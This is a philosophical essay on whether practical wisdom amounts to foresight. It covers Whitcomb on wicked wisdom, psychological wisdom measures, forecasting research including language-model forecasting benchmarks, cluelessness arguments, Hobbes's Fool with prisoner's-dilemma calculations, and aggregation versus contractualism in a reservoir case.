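Swartwood rejects the idea that a wise decision is simply the one with the best outcome for society. He imagines a student, Raheem, whose college has started having useful discussions about racism after someone found a racist note on a car. Raheem discovers that an acquaintance forged the note to start those discussions. If he reveals this, he may damage a cause he believes in, but if he says nothing, the college will keep investigating innocent people. Raheem needs some idea of what each choice will lead to, but even with a complete forecast, he would still have to judge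 how much the deceit and the unfairness matter.

Valerie Tiberius (2008) thinks that wise people live in ways they could sincerely endorse on reflection. They consider how their lives are going, notice conflicts with their values, and make changes. The smoker who dreads his illness and keeps smoking fails this test, and a better forecast wouldn't help him. The moneylender may pass it, since he may look back on his life with complete satisfaction. Tiberius's account excludes him only because it also requires wise people to be empathetic, which he is not.

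### Can a wicked person be wise?

Whitcomb argues that a wicked person can be wise. His example is Mephistopheles, the devil to whom Faust sells his soul. Mephistopheles knows what advice will lead Faust to live badly, so presumably he also knows what advice would lead him to live well. For Whitcomb, practical wisdom is knowing how to live well, and Mephistopheles has that knowledge even though he doesn't act on it. The devil was also once an angel, according to legend. If he was wise then and lost no knowledge when he fell, it seems odd to say that a change in his desires made him unwise.

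Whitcomb also describes a sage who takes a medicine that saves his life but leaves him so depressed that he no longer values or wants a good life. The sage still knows everything he knew before, and visitors who persist can still get good advice from him. Whitcomb would take the advice and hope the sage recovers. He thinks it would be unfair to say that the medicine had destroyed the sage's wisdom as well as his happiness.

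If Whitcomb is right that a wicked person can be wise, we can't dismiss a farsighted agent as unwise merely because he is wicked. That removes one objection to the foresight view but does not establish it. Whitcomb says that knowing how to get what you want is not enough for practical wisdom, because you may have no idea what to want in order to live well. On his account, Mephistopheles is wise because he understands what a good life is, and his ability to predict Faust's ruin is only evidence of that understanding. Even this evidence is doubtful, since someone could know how to ruin a life without knowing what makes one good, just as a poisoner can know what kills people without knowing how to cure them. The moneylender might be wise on this account if he knows that his life is a bad one, but he is only clever if he thinks it is the best life there is.

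The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a wise person with depression would still value living well and would try to get help. If she did not care at all about living well, she might be very knowledgeable but not wise. It also seems deeply irrational to know how to live well and refuse to try. If wisdom is among the highest human virtues, it seems incompatible with a deeply evil character.

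The appeal to virtue won't persuade Whitcomb, who denies that wise people must reliably act wisely. The charge of irrationality is fair to the devil but too harsh on the sage, who is ill and has not refused anything. Whitcomb does accept that wise people are rarely wicked, because he thinks someone who knows how to live well will usually do it, just as someone who knows how to walk well is unlikely to walk badly on purpose.

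### What psychologists count as wisdom

Most people distinguish wisdom from intelligence. Grimm cites research by Delroy Paulhus and colleagues (2002), who asked North American students and adults to name intelligent people and wise people. The intelligent people they named were mostly scientists, politicians and inventors, such as Einstein and Bill Gates. They named moral and spiritual leaders, such as Gandhi and the Buddha, as wise. Only Oprah Winfrey appeared on both lists. The answers don't show which qualities made respondents consider these people wise.

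Robert Sternberg's balance theory (1998) defines wisdom as the use of tacit knowledge, guided by values, to achieve a common good. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people usually pick up from experience without being taught. Igor Grossmann's encyclopedia entry *Wisdom* (2024) describes the balance as one between personal, communal and global interests, including short-term needs and long-term goals. Foresight therefore helps, but someone who secured his own distant future at everyone else's expense would not be balancing these interests. Grimm complains that psychologists assert that wisdom aims at the common good without arguing for it. He thinks they are right, though, because a wise person cares about what is good and important.

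Paul Baltes, Ursula Staudinger and colleagues tried to measure the knowledge that wisdom requires, in a programme known as the Berlin wisdom paradigm. Swartwood describes how participants thought aloud about a difficult problem in life while researchers recorded them. Trained raters then scored the answers on five criteria:

- rich factual knowledge about the meaning and conduct of life
- rich procedural knowledge, or knowing how to deal with life's problems
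- lifespan contextualism, or attention to people's circumstances at different stages of life
- value relativism and tolerance
- recognition and management of uncertainty

One problem concerned a fifteen-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. In a highly rated answer, the respondent said that this is usually not a good thing, but that the girl might have a terminal illness, might have just lost her parents, or might live in another culture or period. The respondent added that one would have to consider how to talk to her and her emotional state. The answer contains very little prediction and is mostly about what someone would need to find out before predicting anything. Under the criterion on uncertainty, people get credit for recognising what they don't know.

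Grossmann and his colleagues study how people reason about difficult social situations. For their 2010 measure, people thought aloud about problems such as tensions between citizens of Tajikistan and Kyrgyz immigrants. The researchers looked for intellectual humility (awareness of the limits of one's knowledge), attention to other people's perspectives, recognition that things may change, efforts to resolve the conflict or find a compromise, and different predictions for different ways that events might go. The measure therefore includes foresight, but people get credit for considering several futures rather than for picking the right one. To validate it, the team had wisdom researchers and counselling professionals rank the answers, which tests whether experts find an answer wise, not whether its predictions come true.

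Grossmann writes that researchers in this field rely too much on questionnaires that ignore a person's situation, and that many use data from a single point in time to claim that wisdom leads to well-being. He also reports that wisdom does not uniformly increase with age.

More fundamentally, Swartwood doubts that any of these methods measures practical wisdom. Researchers can find out what goes with skill at chess because they know who wins, but skill at teaching is harder to judge. In a study of more than 3,000 American teachers, trained raters watched videos of lessons and judged how well the teachers followed good practice, such as giving useful feedback. These ratings did not correlate significantly with gains in students' achievement. One explanation is that the same critical remark may encourage one student and discourage another. To measure practical wisdom, researchers would have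 to know which decisions are good, all things considered, in particular situations, and Swartwood doubts that anyone could write down rules for identifying them.

Swartwood points out that a clever undergraduate who had worked hard in an anthropology class could have given the highly rated answer about the girl without being good at such decisions. An unwise political strategist might do well on the measure of wise reasoning, because he is good at seeing other perspectives and planning for different outcomes. Swartwood accepts that the tests probably identify qualities that wise people need, much as chess players need to know the rules. His standard may be too strict for the worst decisions, since people agree that many decisions are foolish, but it is reasonable for the hard cases in which we most want a wise person's advice.

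Forecasts are easier to test than wisdom. Once the predicted date has passed, researchers can compare the prediction with what happened without first agreeing on what makes a good life.

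## How far ahead can consequences be foreseen?

Psychologists have been scoring predictions of political events since the 1980s, including a few made 25 years ahead. Some of these were more accurate than sceptics expected, though only on a narrow range of questions. Philosophers have raised the separate problem that most effects of any act may be impossible to forecast, even if forecasters improve a great deal.

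### How to score a forecast

A commentator who says a war "may well" break out can claim to have been right whatever happens. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives imprecise wording as one reason it is so hard to learn from old forecasts. Researchers who want to score forecasts therefore ask for a probability and a date.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as her probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% probability should happen. But calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Suppose nine of forty disputed borders will move in the next 25 years. Someone who knew only that rate could give every border a probability of 22.5% and be perfectly calibrated, but she could not tell anyone which borders to worry about.

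The Brier score measures calibration together with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. For a single yes-or-no question it is

Brier score = (f − x)²

where f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If she gave 90% to an event that happened, she scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If it did not happen, she scores 0.9² = 0.81. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The person who gave every border 22.5% would average about 0.17. A forecaster can't expect to gain by shading her estimates to sound bolder or safer, because her expected score is best when she reports what she really thinks. Over many questions, the score also separates good forecasters from lucky ones, which Hobbes could not do by looking at one outcome.

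### Experts, crowds and machines

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert forecasting and reported it in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). For almost twenty years he questioned 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. According to Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, an expert usually rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the three ratings had to add up to 10. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) puts the total at about 29,000 predictions, while ayjay (2010), in *the dismal performance*, quotes 82,361. The larger figure probably counts each of the three outcomes separately.

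The experts found it hard to beat even simple statistical rules, such as predicting that things would change as often as they had in the past. Specialists also struggled to do better than experts from other fields. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins concludes from the book that experts forecast badly but still better than other people, a milder lesson than the one many readers drew, that expertise was worthless. Most of the questions concerned the next one, three or five years. Accuracy fell for more distant events, but the main study had no data on whether anyone could forecast more than five years ahead.

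Later tournaments had better forecasters and even shorter horizons. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran one from 2011 to 2015 in which five teams answered hundreds of questions. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most questions concerned events more than a month but less than a year away. One asked whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The winning team, run by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, trained its volunteers in probability, had them work in groups, and put the top 2% from the first year into elite groups. All three measures improved accuracy. This is good evidence that people can learn to forecast over periods of less than a year.

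Language models have improved quickly at the same kind of question. In a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus between July and October 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 did not do significantly better than someone who answers 50% every time, and it did clearly worse than the median forecast of the human crowd. By October 2025 the gap was much smaller. On its continuing test, ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. It projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. If that trend has held, the best systems are now roughly as accurate as the best people at forecasting weeks or months ahead.

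Nobody knows how well these systems would forecast decades ahead. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so in October 2026 its oldest forecasts are about three and a half years old. Researchers can't easily get round this by asking a model to "predict" past events, since the text used to train it may contain the answers.

### Twenty-five years ahead

Tetlock had also asked small groups of forecasters much longer-range questions in 1988 and 1997, and the last outcomes weren't known until 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The forecasters had estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and conduct at least one test explosion as proof, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they had also estimated how likely various national borders were to change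 through secession, force or negotiation.

The researchers compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One always predicts no change. The other gives every country the rate at which changes actually occurred, which is a demanding standard because nobody could have known that rate in advance. These were the average Brier scores:

| Question and horizon | Always "no change" | True rate of change | Non-experts | Experts |
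|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, the experts clearly beat both rules and the non-experts at 10 and 25 years. Over the longest period, they gave an average probability of 72% to cases where a country did go nuclear and 9% to cases where it did not. When experts put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. One forecaster explained in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but were under strong pressure not to, and that the main worries were South Asia and North Korea. India and Pakistan tested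 weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

On borders, both groups still beat the simple rules, but specialists did no better than anyone else. Their error also grew with time about two and a half times as fast as it did on nuclear weapons. The experts gave an average probability of only 37% to the border changes that happened within 25 years. How far ahead people can see depends heavily on the subject, because building a bomb takes years of visible work, while a single coup or lost battle can move a border.

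The study was small, with 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Only 15 of them were experts on nuclear weapons, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a chance, and they admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Their result shows that forecasting 25 years ahead is sometimes possible, but it is weak evidence that it can be done in general.

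A good forecasting record on slow changes is weak evidence of who will foresee a sudden catastrophe, which is when foresight would be most useful. In 1997, experts on nuclear weapons put the chance of someone using one in combat within ten years at 5%, and other forecasters put it at 13%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. If someone had, the experts would have scored worse, with 0.85 against the others' 0.73 (lower scores are better).

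The forecasters in these studies predicted events, but the foresight view requires a wise agent to predict the consequences of its own acts, which is harder to test. To know what sanctions on Pakistan achieved, for example, one would have to know what Pakistan would have done without them. Nobody can observe what would have followed from a choice that was not made, so nobody can score a forecast about it.

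### The bandit and Hitler's ancestor

James Lenman's paper *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) uses that gap to object to consequentialism. Lenman imagines a bandit raiding a village in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC. On an impulse, the bandit spares a pregnant woman, which seems to be the one good thing he does that day. But the woman is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler, who would never have existed if the bandit had killed her.

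The case is unusual only because we know how it ended. Killing someone, saving someone or having a child changes which people exist later. Those people have children too, and everything they and their descendants do is partly a consequence of the first act. No one can foresee more than a tiny part of the total consequences. Lenman argues that if the total decides which act is right, we have almost no idea which acts are right. This is called cluelessness, which means having no good grounds for judging which act has the better total consequences.

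Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) present the argument as a reduction to absurdity. Hitler's starting the Holocaust also greatly changed who would exist afterwards, so if consequentialism is true, it is nearly impossible to tell whether he acted wrongly. But it is easy to tell, so consequentialism is false. The notes also give the response that history may not depend so much on individuals, and that the Holocaust might have happened without Hitler. That might weaken the story about the bandit, but the general problem remains because the woman's other descendants also made some difference.

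The foresight view has the same problem. By its standard, the bandit's mercy was unwise, even though nobody could have foreseen the consequences. The view therefore implies that nobody in the village was wise, and that probably nobody is wise now.

### When unknown effects cancel out

Greaves (2016) explains in *Cluelessness* why the remote effects of an action don't shrink with time. If you stop to help an old lady across the road, you change when you both reach every later point on your journeys, and you delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child it is. The number of people whose existence depends on your stop will grow with each generation.

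An act's good and bad remote effects don't roughly cancel just because there are many of them. Suppose an act has 10,000 remote effects, each equally likely to make the world one unit better or one unit worse. Most of them offset each other, but the net effect, good or bad, averages about 80 units, and this average grows with the square root of the number of effects. If the act's visible benefit is one unit, the net remote effect will almost certainly be larger. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will actually turn out better than another.

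She thinks we can still choose sensibly by using expected value. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her does. Before the act, each of the 10,000 effects is as likely to be good as bad, so together they add nothing to its expected value, and the choice depends only on the visible benefit of one unit. On this view, the bandit was right to spare the woman, given what he could know.

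Lenman objects that this reply depends on a principle of indifference, under which we give equal probability to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle can contradict itself. If you know only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf, it seems to imply a probability of one half that the cover is red, since it will be either red or not red, but also a much lower probability, since red is only one of many colours.

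Greaves accepts that an unrestricted principle of indifference fails but denies that we should abandon every version of it. Someone who rejected every version would have trouble saying why a coin he knows nothing about has an even chance of landing heads. Mason, in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), goes further and holds that practical rationality collapses without the principle, even though we can't defend it independently. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, assumes even less. It argues that saving a child has an expected value of one life saved, and that our ignorance of the distant future is not by itself a reason against saving the child.

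These replies seem right about the old lady and the bandit, but they also change what foresight means. The agent who helps the old lady has predicted that the old lady will get across the road, and has judged that nothing else the agent knows should affect the choice. She has not predicted the long-run consequences of helping.

Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, doubts that even a perfect predictor could compare acts by all their actual results. If you help an old lady instead of going to the pub, the comparison requires a fact about everything that would have happened if you had gone to the pub. But if someone had later tossed a coin in that history, there is no fact about how it would have landed, only a chance of each result. Hájek thinks the same is true of which child a couple would have conceived, and so of all that child's descendants.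 Even if the laws of nature leave nothing to chance, "going to the pub" doesn't specify the millisecond at which you would have walked in, and a difference of a millisecond could change the rest of history.

Some philosophers think there are facts about what would have happened if we had chosen differently, although nobody can discover them. If Hájek is right, though, the options we turn down have no definite long-run consequences, and even an ideally wise agent could know at most how likely each result would have been.

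### When they don't

Expected value is much less help in what Greaves calls complex cases. In these cases, there are specific reasons to think one act will have substantially better remote effects and different reasons to think the other will, and nobody knows how to weigh the two sets of reasons against each other.

Her main example is a charity that gives out bednets to protect children from malaria. Researchers have fairly good data on how many deaths the nets prevent. But preventing a child's death also affects the size of the population, both directly and through how many children families later choose to have. Whether a larger population is good or bad depends on complicated arguments about overcrowding, resources and growth. Outside funding might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves. These effects could well be larger than the benefit to the child.

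A small calculation brings out the difficulty. Suppose the child gains 60 years of life, and that the knock-on effects are worth either 200 years of life or minus 200. If *p* is the probability that they are good, the expected value of the net is

60 + 200p − 200(1 − p) = 400p − 140

The result is 140 at *p* = 0.7 and −20 at *p* = 0.3. Setting *p* at one half was reasonable in the old lady's case because each story had an exact counterpart on the other side, but the arguments about population have no such counterparts. If all values between 0.3 and 0.7 are equally reasonable given the evidence, the evidence doesn't show whether the nets do more good than harm.

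Greaves suggests that an agent in this position should perhaps hold a whole set of probabilities instead of picking one. The agent then needs a rule for choosing, and Greaves considers three, none of which settles whether the donor should give. A permissive rule allows an act unless some alternative beats it on every probability in the set, so it allows both giving and not giving. A strict rule forbids an act if any alternative beats it on even one of them, so it allows neither. The third rule leaves it indeterminate whether either act is allowed, and Greaves finds it the most promising explanation of why such decisions feel so uncomfortable.

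Such cases are common. Greaves mentions decisions about going to war, raising taxes, taking a job and having children. Someone who cares only about his own family can be clueless too, so the problem affects prudence in the modern sense as well as concern for humanity. She notes that most people make these choices without much distress, and wonders whether the donor's discomfort is excessive. If people choose calmly without knowing the long-run consequences, that confirms that something besides foresight is guiding them.

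The line between simple and complex cases may not be sharp either. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects the distinction and concludes that cluelessness is worse than Greaves believes. One can invent specific reasons even in the case of the old lady, who might be on her way to vote. But a reason too weak to bet on is different from a serious dispute about population, and most small acts of kindness seem to involve only weak reasons.

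### Does our influence fade?

Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) models a different possibility, that our influence on the future becomes weaker and less predictable with time. Suppose an act makes some good state of the world more likely, such as the survival of civilisation. In each later year there is a small chance, *r*, of an event that wipes out whatever difference the act made. A later catastrophe, for example, might end civilisation whether or not we had saved it earlier. The probability that the difference lasts for *t* years is then

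e^(−rt)

If *r*, the chance each year that the difference disappears, is one in a thousand, the difference has about a 90% chance of lasting a century, a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, and less than a one in ten thousand chance of lasting ten thousand years. On average it lasts a thousand years. This yearly risk has the same effect as a discount factor of about 0.999 a year, but it comes from doubt about whether the difference will survive, so even someone who follows Sidgwick can accept it.

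The value of acting for the distant future then depends on *r* and on how much is at stake. If humanity stays on Earth, a moderate *r* can make nearer benefits more important. If humanity might spread through space, the value at stake could grow fast enough to outweigh the fading for a very long time. Tarsney concludes that someone who simply maximises expected value has a strong case for concentrating on the distant future, but that on some plausible assumptions this case depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical benefits. Betting everything on such probabilities doesn't seem especially wise, even if the arithmetic is correct.

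Tarsney's model is useful against the claim that all influence disappears within a few generations. It doesn't help the bednet donor, because it assumes we already know that the act pushes the world in a good direction.

### Rules of thumb and outcomes nobody has imagined

David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen's *Heuristics for Clueless Agents* (2020) starts from the agent's need to decide, and distinguishes whether an act is the best one from whether the agent chose it reasonably. Estimating the effects of every choice for the next thousand years would take all of an agent's time and produce mostly noise, so a simple rule that ignores most of those effects can be the more rational way to decide.

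Tetlock's early results fit this suggestion well, since simple rules often did better than experts who took account of much more. But we know this only because the forecasts came due and he scored them. A rule such as "save the child in front of you" has an excellent record on the consequences people have observed, but no record on those five hundred years later. Thorstad and Mogensen give a good answer to someone paralysed by cluelessness, and an agent who follows it may well be wise, but that agent still knows no more about the long run than before.

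In *The Challenge of Unawareness for Impartial Altruist Action Guidance*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) argues that the difficulty goes deeper than uncertain probabilities, because we have never thought of many of the possible outcomes of our acts and understand others only very vaguely. A town council planning a reservoir in 1900 could not have given a probability to radioactive fallout settling on the water, because nobody had the idea of fallout. The council could have added "anything else" to its calculation, but it would not have known what probability to give it.

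DiGiovanni rejects the natural reply that unimagined outcomes balance out, as they do for the old lady. The outcomes we have thought of are not a random sample of all outcomes, and knowing nothing about the rest is no evidence that they are evenly divided between good and bad. He concludes that someone who tries to weigh all consequences impartially, for everyone and for all time, will often have no grounds for preferring any option. That conclusion is probably too strong for choices like the bandit's, where the unimagined outcomes seem to bear equally on both options. But it is hard to rebut for large, deliberate attempts to steer history, where people most want long-range foresight.

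His argument is weaker against more limited aims. A council that wants clean water for the town for fifty years can list most of what might go wrong, and engineers have seen enough old dams to estimate how long a new one will last. The shorter the council's horizon and the more definite its goal, the less an unimagined outcome is likely to matter. But it gains this security by leaving many consequences out of consideration, some of which may be very bad for somebody.

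### An ideal or a guide?

The foresight view could still describe ideal wisdom. An ideal agent would know the chances of every outcome of every option, including outcomes that no human being has imagined, and would choose accordingly. Neither the forecasting studies nor the arguments about cluelessness show that such an agent would be unwise. But no real person comes close to this ideal, it is not clear how one could imitate it, and it would be foolish to copy the agent's confidence without having its knowledge.

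A more modest version of the view can guide real people. On this version, they should find out what they can about the consequences of their acts, be well calibrated about what they find, and let how far ahead they look depend on the subject. That could be 25 years for the spread of nuclear weapons and much less for the borders of a troubled region. Someone who ignores consequences that are easy to foresee is usually foolish, so we can still say that wisdom requires some foresight. But we can't say it requires correct predictions about the distant future unless we are prepared to say that nobody has ever been wise about anything that mattered for long.

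Retreating to this version creates a problem for a defender of the foresight view. The modest agent is wise partly because it recognises the limits of its knowledge, which is close to what the Berlin researchers gave people credit for when they managed uncertainty well. A defender might call this a second kind of foresight, about one's own forecasts, and calibration does show that people can measure and improve it. But knowing that a forecast is worthless is not enough to decide what to do. The bednet donor still has to decide whether to give, and the council whether to build. They need some other basis for the decision, such as a promise they have made, a duty to the people in front of them, or a reason to keep their options open until they know more.

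## Does foresight protect the people who bear the costs?

A promise guides an agent that can't tell what the next century holds. If kept, it also protects the person who received it. Defenders of the foresight view have long argued that a farsighted agent will keep its promises even if it cares only about itself, because cheats eventually lose the trust they depend on. If that is right, a council that looks far enough ahead will protect the villagers above the town even if it isn't kind.

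### Hobbes and the Fool

Hobbes made this argument in chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, "Of Other Laws of Nature" (Standard Ebooks). He imagines a Fool who tells himself that there is no such thing as justice. The Fool accepts that people make covenants and call it unjust to break them. But he thinks each person is responsible for his own survival and contentment, so he sees no reason to keep a covenant when breaking it would benefit him. His strongest example is a prize, such as a kingdom, large enough that the winner can ignore everyone else's power.

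Hobbes's argument against breaking covenants applies to someone whose partner has already performed, or whom some power can compel to perform. Where nobody can enforce an agreement and neither side has acted on it yet, he thinks there is no valid covenant to break. If a person does something that tends to his own destruction, as far as anyone can foresee, a lucky accident may save him, but it does not make the act "reasonably or wisely done". Hobbes argues that cheating tends to destruction because nobody's own strength or wit is enough to survive without allies. Someone who declares it reasonable to deceive his allies can join or stay in a society only if the other members misjudge him, and he can't count on that. A usurper can't reasonably expect to win his kingdom either, and if he does win it, he teaches others how to take it from him.

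On this account, the Fool is shortsighted because he sees the gain from cheating but not how it will hurt him. This is a good reply to people who cheat openly, but a weaker one to those who cheat in secret. Springborg (2010), in *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King*, describes Kinch Hoekstra's distinction between a Silent Fool, who keeps his opinion to himself, an Explicit Fool, who states it, and a Flagrant Fool, who shows it by his conduct. Hoekstra thinks Hobbes was attacking Fools who make their opinion known. Springborg disagrees, because Hobbes first mentions what the Fool says in his heart and only then adds that he sometimes says it aloud. She thinks Hobbes had in mind a madman whose rebellion destroys both himself and his people. But she also remarks that free riding makes fools of those who keep the contract, not of the free rider. Whichever Fool Hobbes meant, his argument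 protects the victims of a secret cheat only if the cheat is likely to get caught.

### How patient does a selfish agent have to be?

Game theorists can use the prisoner's dilemma to calculate how much foresight Hobbes's argument requires. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised this type of puzzle in 1950, and Albert Tucker named it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

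Now suppose they play round after round with no fixed end, and each has a discount factor of δ per round. Each player cooperates until the other defects, and after that defects forever, a strategy known as grim trigger. Against an opponent who plays this way, the two options are worth:

- Always cooperate: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- Defect now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which gives

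δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

A player with a discount factor δ of 0.9 gets 30 by cooperating and 14 by defecting, so he cooperates. With a δ of 0.3, he gets about 4.3 by cooperating and 5.4 by defecting, so he defects. *Repeated Games* defines the general threshold for δ as the extra gain from defecting once, divided by the difference between the defector's payoff and the payoff under punishment.

This supports Hobbes, within limits. Cooperation requires more patience when the temptation to cheat is bigger. *Discounted Repeated Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, raises the payoff for cheating from 5 to 10, and the threshold rises to 7/9, or about 0.78. If the prize were a kingdom worth 100, it would be about 0.98. Even farsighted enemies may never cooperate. According to lecture slides from the University of Georgia, two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither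 can do better by changing strategy alone.

Secrecy raises the threshold too. Suppose the victim recognises each act of cheating only with probability *q*, perhaps because a bad harvest would explain the loss equally well. Cheating then gains 2 now and risks, with probability *q*, a loss of 2 in every later round. Honesty pays only if

δ ≥ 1/(1 + q)

If the victim always notices, the threshold discount factor is still 0.5. If he notices one time in ten, it is about 0.91. If he never notices, no discount factor below 1 is high enough, so the Silent Fool is right about his own interests.

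### Victims who cannot hit back

Grim trigger protects a victim because he can make later rounds worse for the cheat. If he has nothing to withhold, the stronger party can collect 5 in every round. Exploiting him is then worth 5/(1 − δ), while treating him fairly is worth 3/(1 − δ), so a selfish agent gains more by exploiting him at every discount factor. Foresight strengthens that agent's motive to exploit him, because the difference rises from 20 when δ is 0.9 to 200 when it is 0.99.

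The reservoir is even worse for the villagers because the game is played only once, so they have no later round in which to retaliate after the valley is flooded.

Hobbes's theory of justice also leaves such people out. He describes a master who orders his servant to give money to a stranger. If the servant disobeys, he injures his master, whom he had agreed to obey. The stranger loses the money, but the servant had no obligation to him "and therefore could not injure him". The town has no covenant with the village, so under Hobbes's theory it could damage the villagers without doing them an injustice.

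Hobbes also lists laws of nature that require people to accept others as equals and not to claim rights they would refuse to others. He sums up all these laws as not doing to others what you would not want done to yourself. But his reason for recognising equality is that people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, which is a reason to be fair to people whose hostility you have cause to fear.

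Powerless people usually have some defences. The villagers might find a lawyer, a newspaper or a sympathetic minister, and a selfish council that foresaw a scandal might leave them alone. Their safety would then depend on other people's concern for them, which the council merely took into account. Animals have less protection. A farmer may predict that frightened hens lay fewer eggs and so treat them gently, but only as far as gentleness is profitable. People not yet born have the least protection. Someone who buries leaking barrels that will poison a well in two hundred years will never meet the people who are harmed.

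### Two plans with the same total

The impartial agent that Sidgwick's principles recommend avoids these problems, which makes it a much better neighbour than the Fool. It gives full weight to the villagers' losses even if they can't retaliate. Because it is temporally neutral, it also gives full weight to the harm from the poisoned well, no matter when that harm occurs.

Suppose this agent has to choose between two plans for the reservoir, and every forecast is perfect. One unit of well-being is the value of a year of good life.

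| | Each of 10,000 townspeople | Each of 100 villagers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: flood the village | +0.02 | −1 | 200 − 100 = 100 |
| Plan B: pay for a costlier scheme | +0.01 | 0 | 100 − 0 = 100 |

Under Plan A, each townsperson gains the equivalent of about a week, and each villager loses a year. Under Plan B, each townsperson gains about half a week, and nobody loses anything. Both totals are 100, so an agent who ranks plans only by their totals has no reason to prefer either. The forecasts are already perfect, so better forecasting can't help the agent choose.

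The agent could break the tie in favour of the villagers, but a slightly larger gain for the town would remove that protection. If a better pump raised each townsperson's gain under Plan A from 0.02 to 0.021, the plan's total would rise to 110 and the agent would flood the village. Each townsperson would be only about four days better off than under Plan B.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that this way of choosing treats a society as if it were one person. Someone can sensibly accept a painful hour at the dentist for years without toothache, because the same person gets both. Rawls objected that utilitarians extend this reasoning to everyone at once and so do not take the distinction between persons seriously. Robert Nozick made a similar point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that there are only individual people, with no social being that makes a sacrifice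 for its own greater good, so a person who suffers for the others gets nothing in return. Philosophers call this concern the separateness of persons.

As Curran (2025) explains in *Longtermism and aggregation*, some philosophers argue against combining small harms to many people into one large complaint because nobody experiences the combined harm. Similarly, Plan A brings the town 200 units of benefit, but no townsperson gets more than 0.02.

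An aggregationist, someone who thinks we should add up gains and losses across people, can reply that she doesn't mistake many people for one. She adds up their interests because each person matters equally. This answers the charge of confusion, but she still has to explain why giving each townsperson a week justifies taking a year from someone who will never drink the water.

### Compensation that nobody has to pay

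One explanation is that the winners could compensate the losers. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed closely related tests for policies that help some people and harm others. Under Kaldor's test, a policy is an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers fully and still be better off.

Plan A passes this test when compared with doing nothing. If people could transfer well-being like money, each townsperson could give up 0.01 units, which would raise 100 units, or one for each villager. The villagers would then break even and the townspeople would keep a gain of 0.01 each, which is the same distribution as under Plan B.

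But the Kaldor-Hicks test requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, and Kaldor left it to politicians to decide whether the winners should. The town can therefore pass the test, keep all the money and leave the villagers a year worse off. If anything, a villager has more reason to be angry if he learns that the town could easily have compensated him.

Economists sometimes defend the test by pointing out that a government makes many decisions, so a valley that loses from one may gain from others, and over time everyone may gain more than they lose. This defence is good when losses fall at random, but it fails when the same communities keep losing. A council that looks for the cheapest land and the weakest opposition will tend to choose poor or distant communities again and again.

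### Whose complaint is strongest?

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism offers a way to compare the plans without adding people's gains together. He holds that an act is right if it is permitted by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* describes two restrictions on objections to a principle. People can object only to how it affects them personally, and nobody can add one person's objection to another's, so objections are compared one individual against another.

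A villager would be one unit worse off under Plan A than under Plan B, while a townsperson would be 0.01 units worse off under Plan B than under Plan A. The villager's complaint is a hundred times as strong, so the council should choose Plan B. Adding townspeople makes no difference, because each one adds another complaint of 0.01 without making any complaint stronger.

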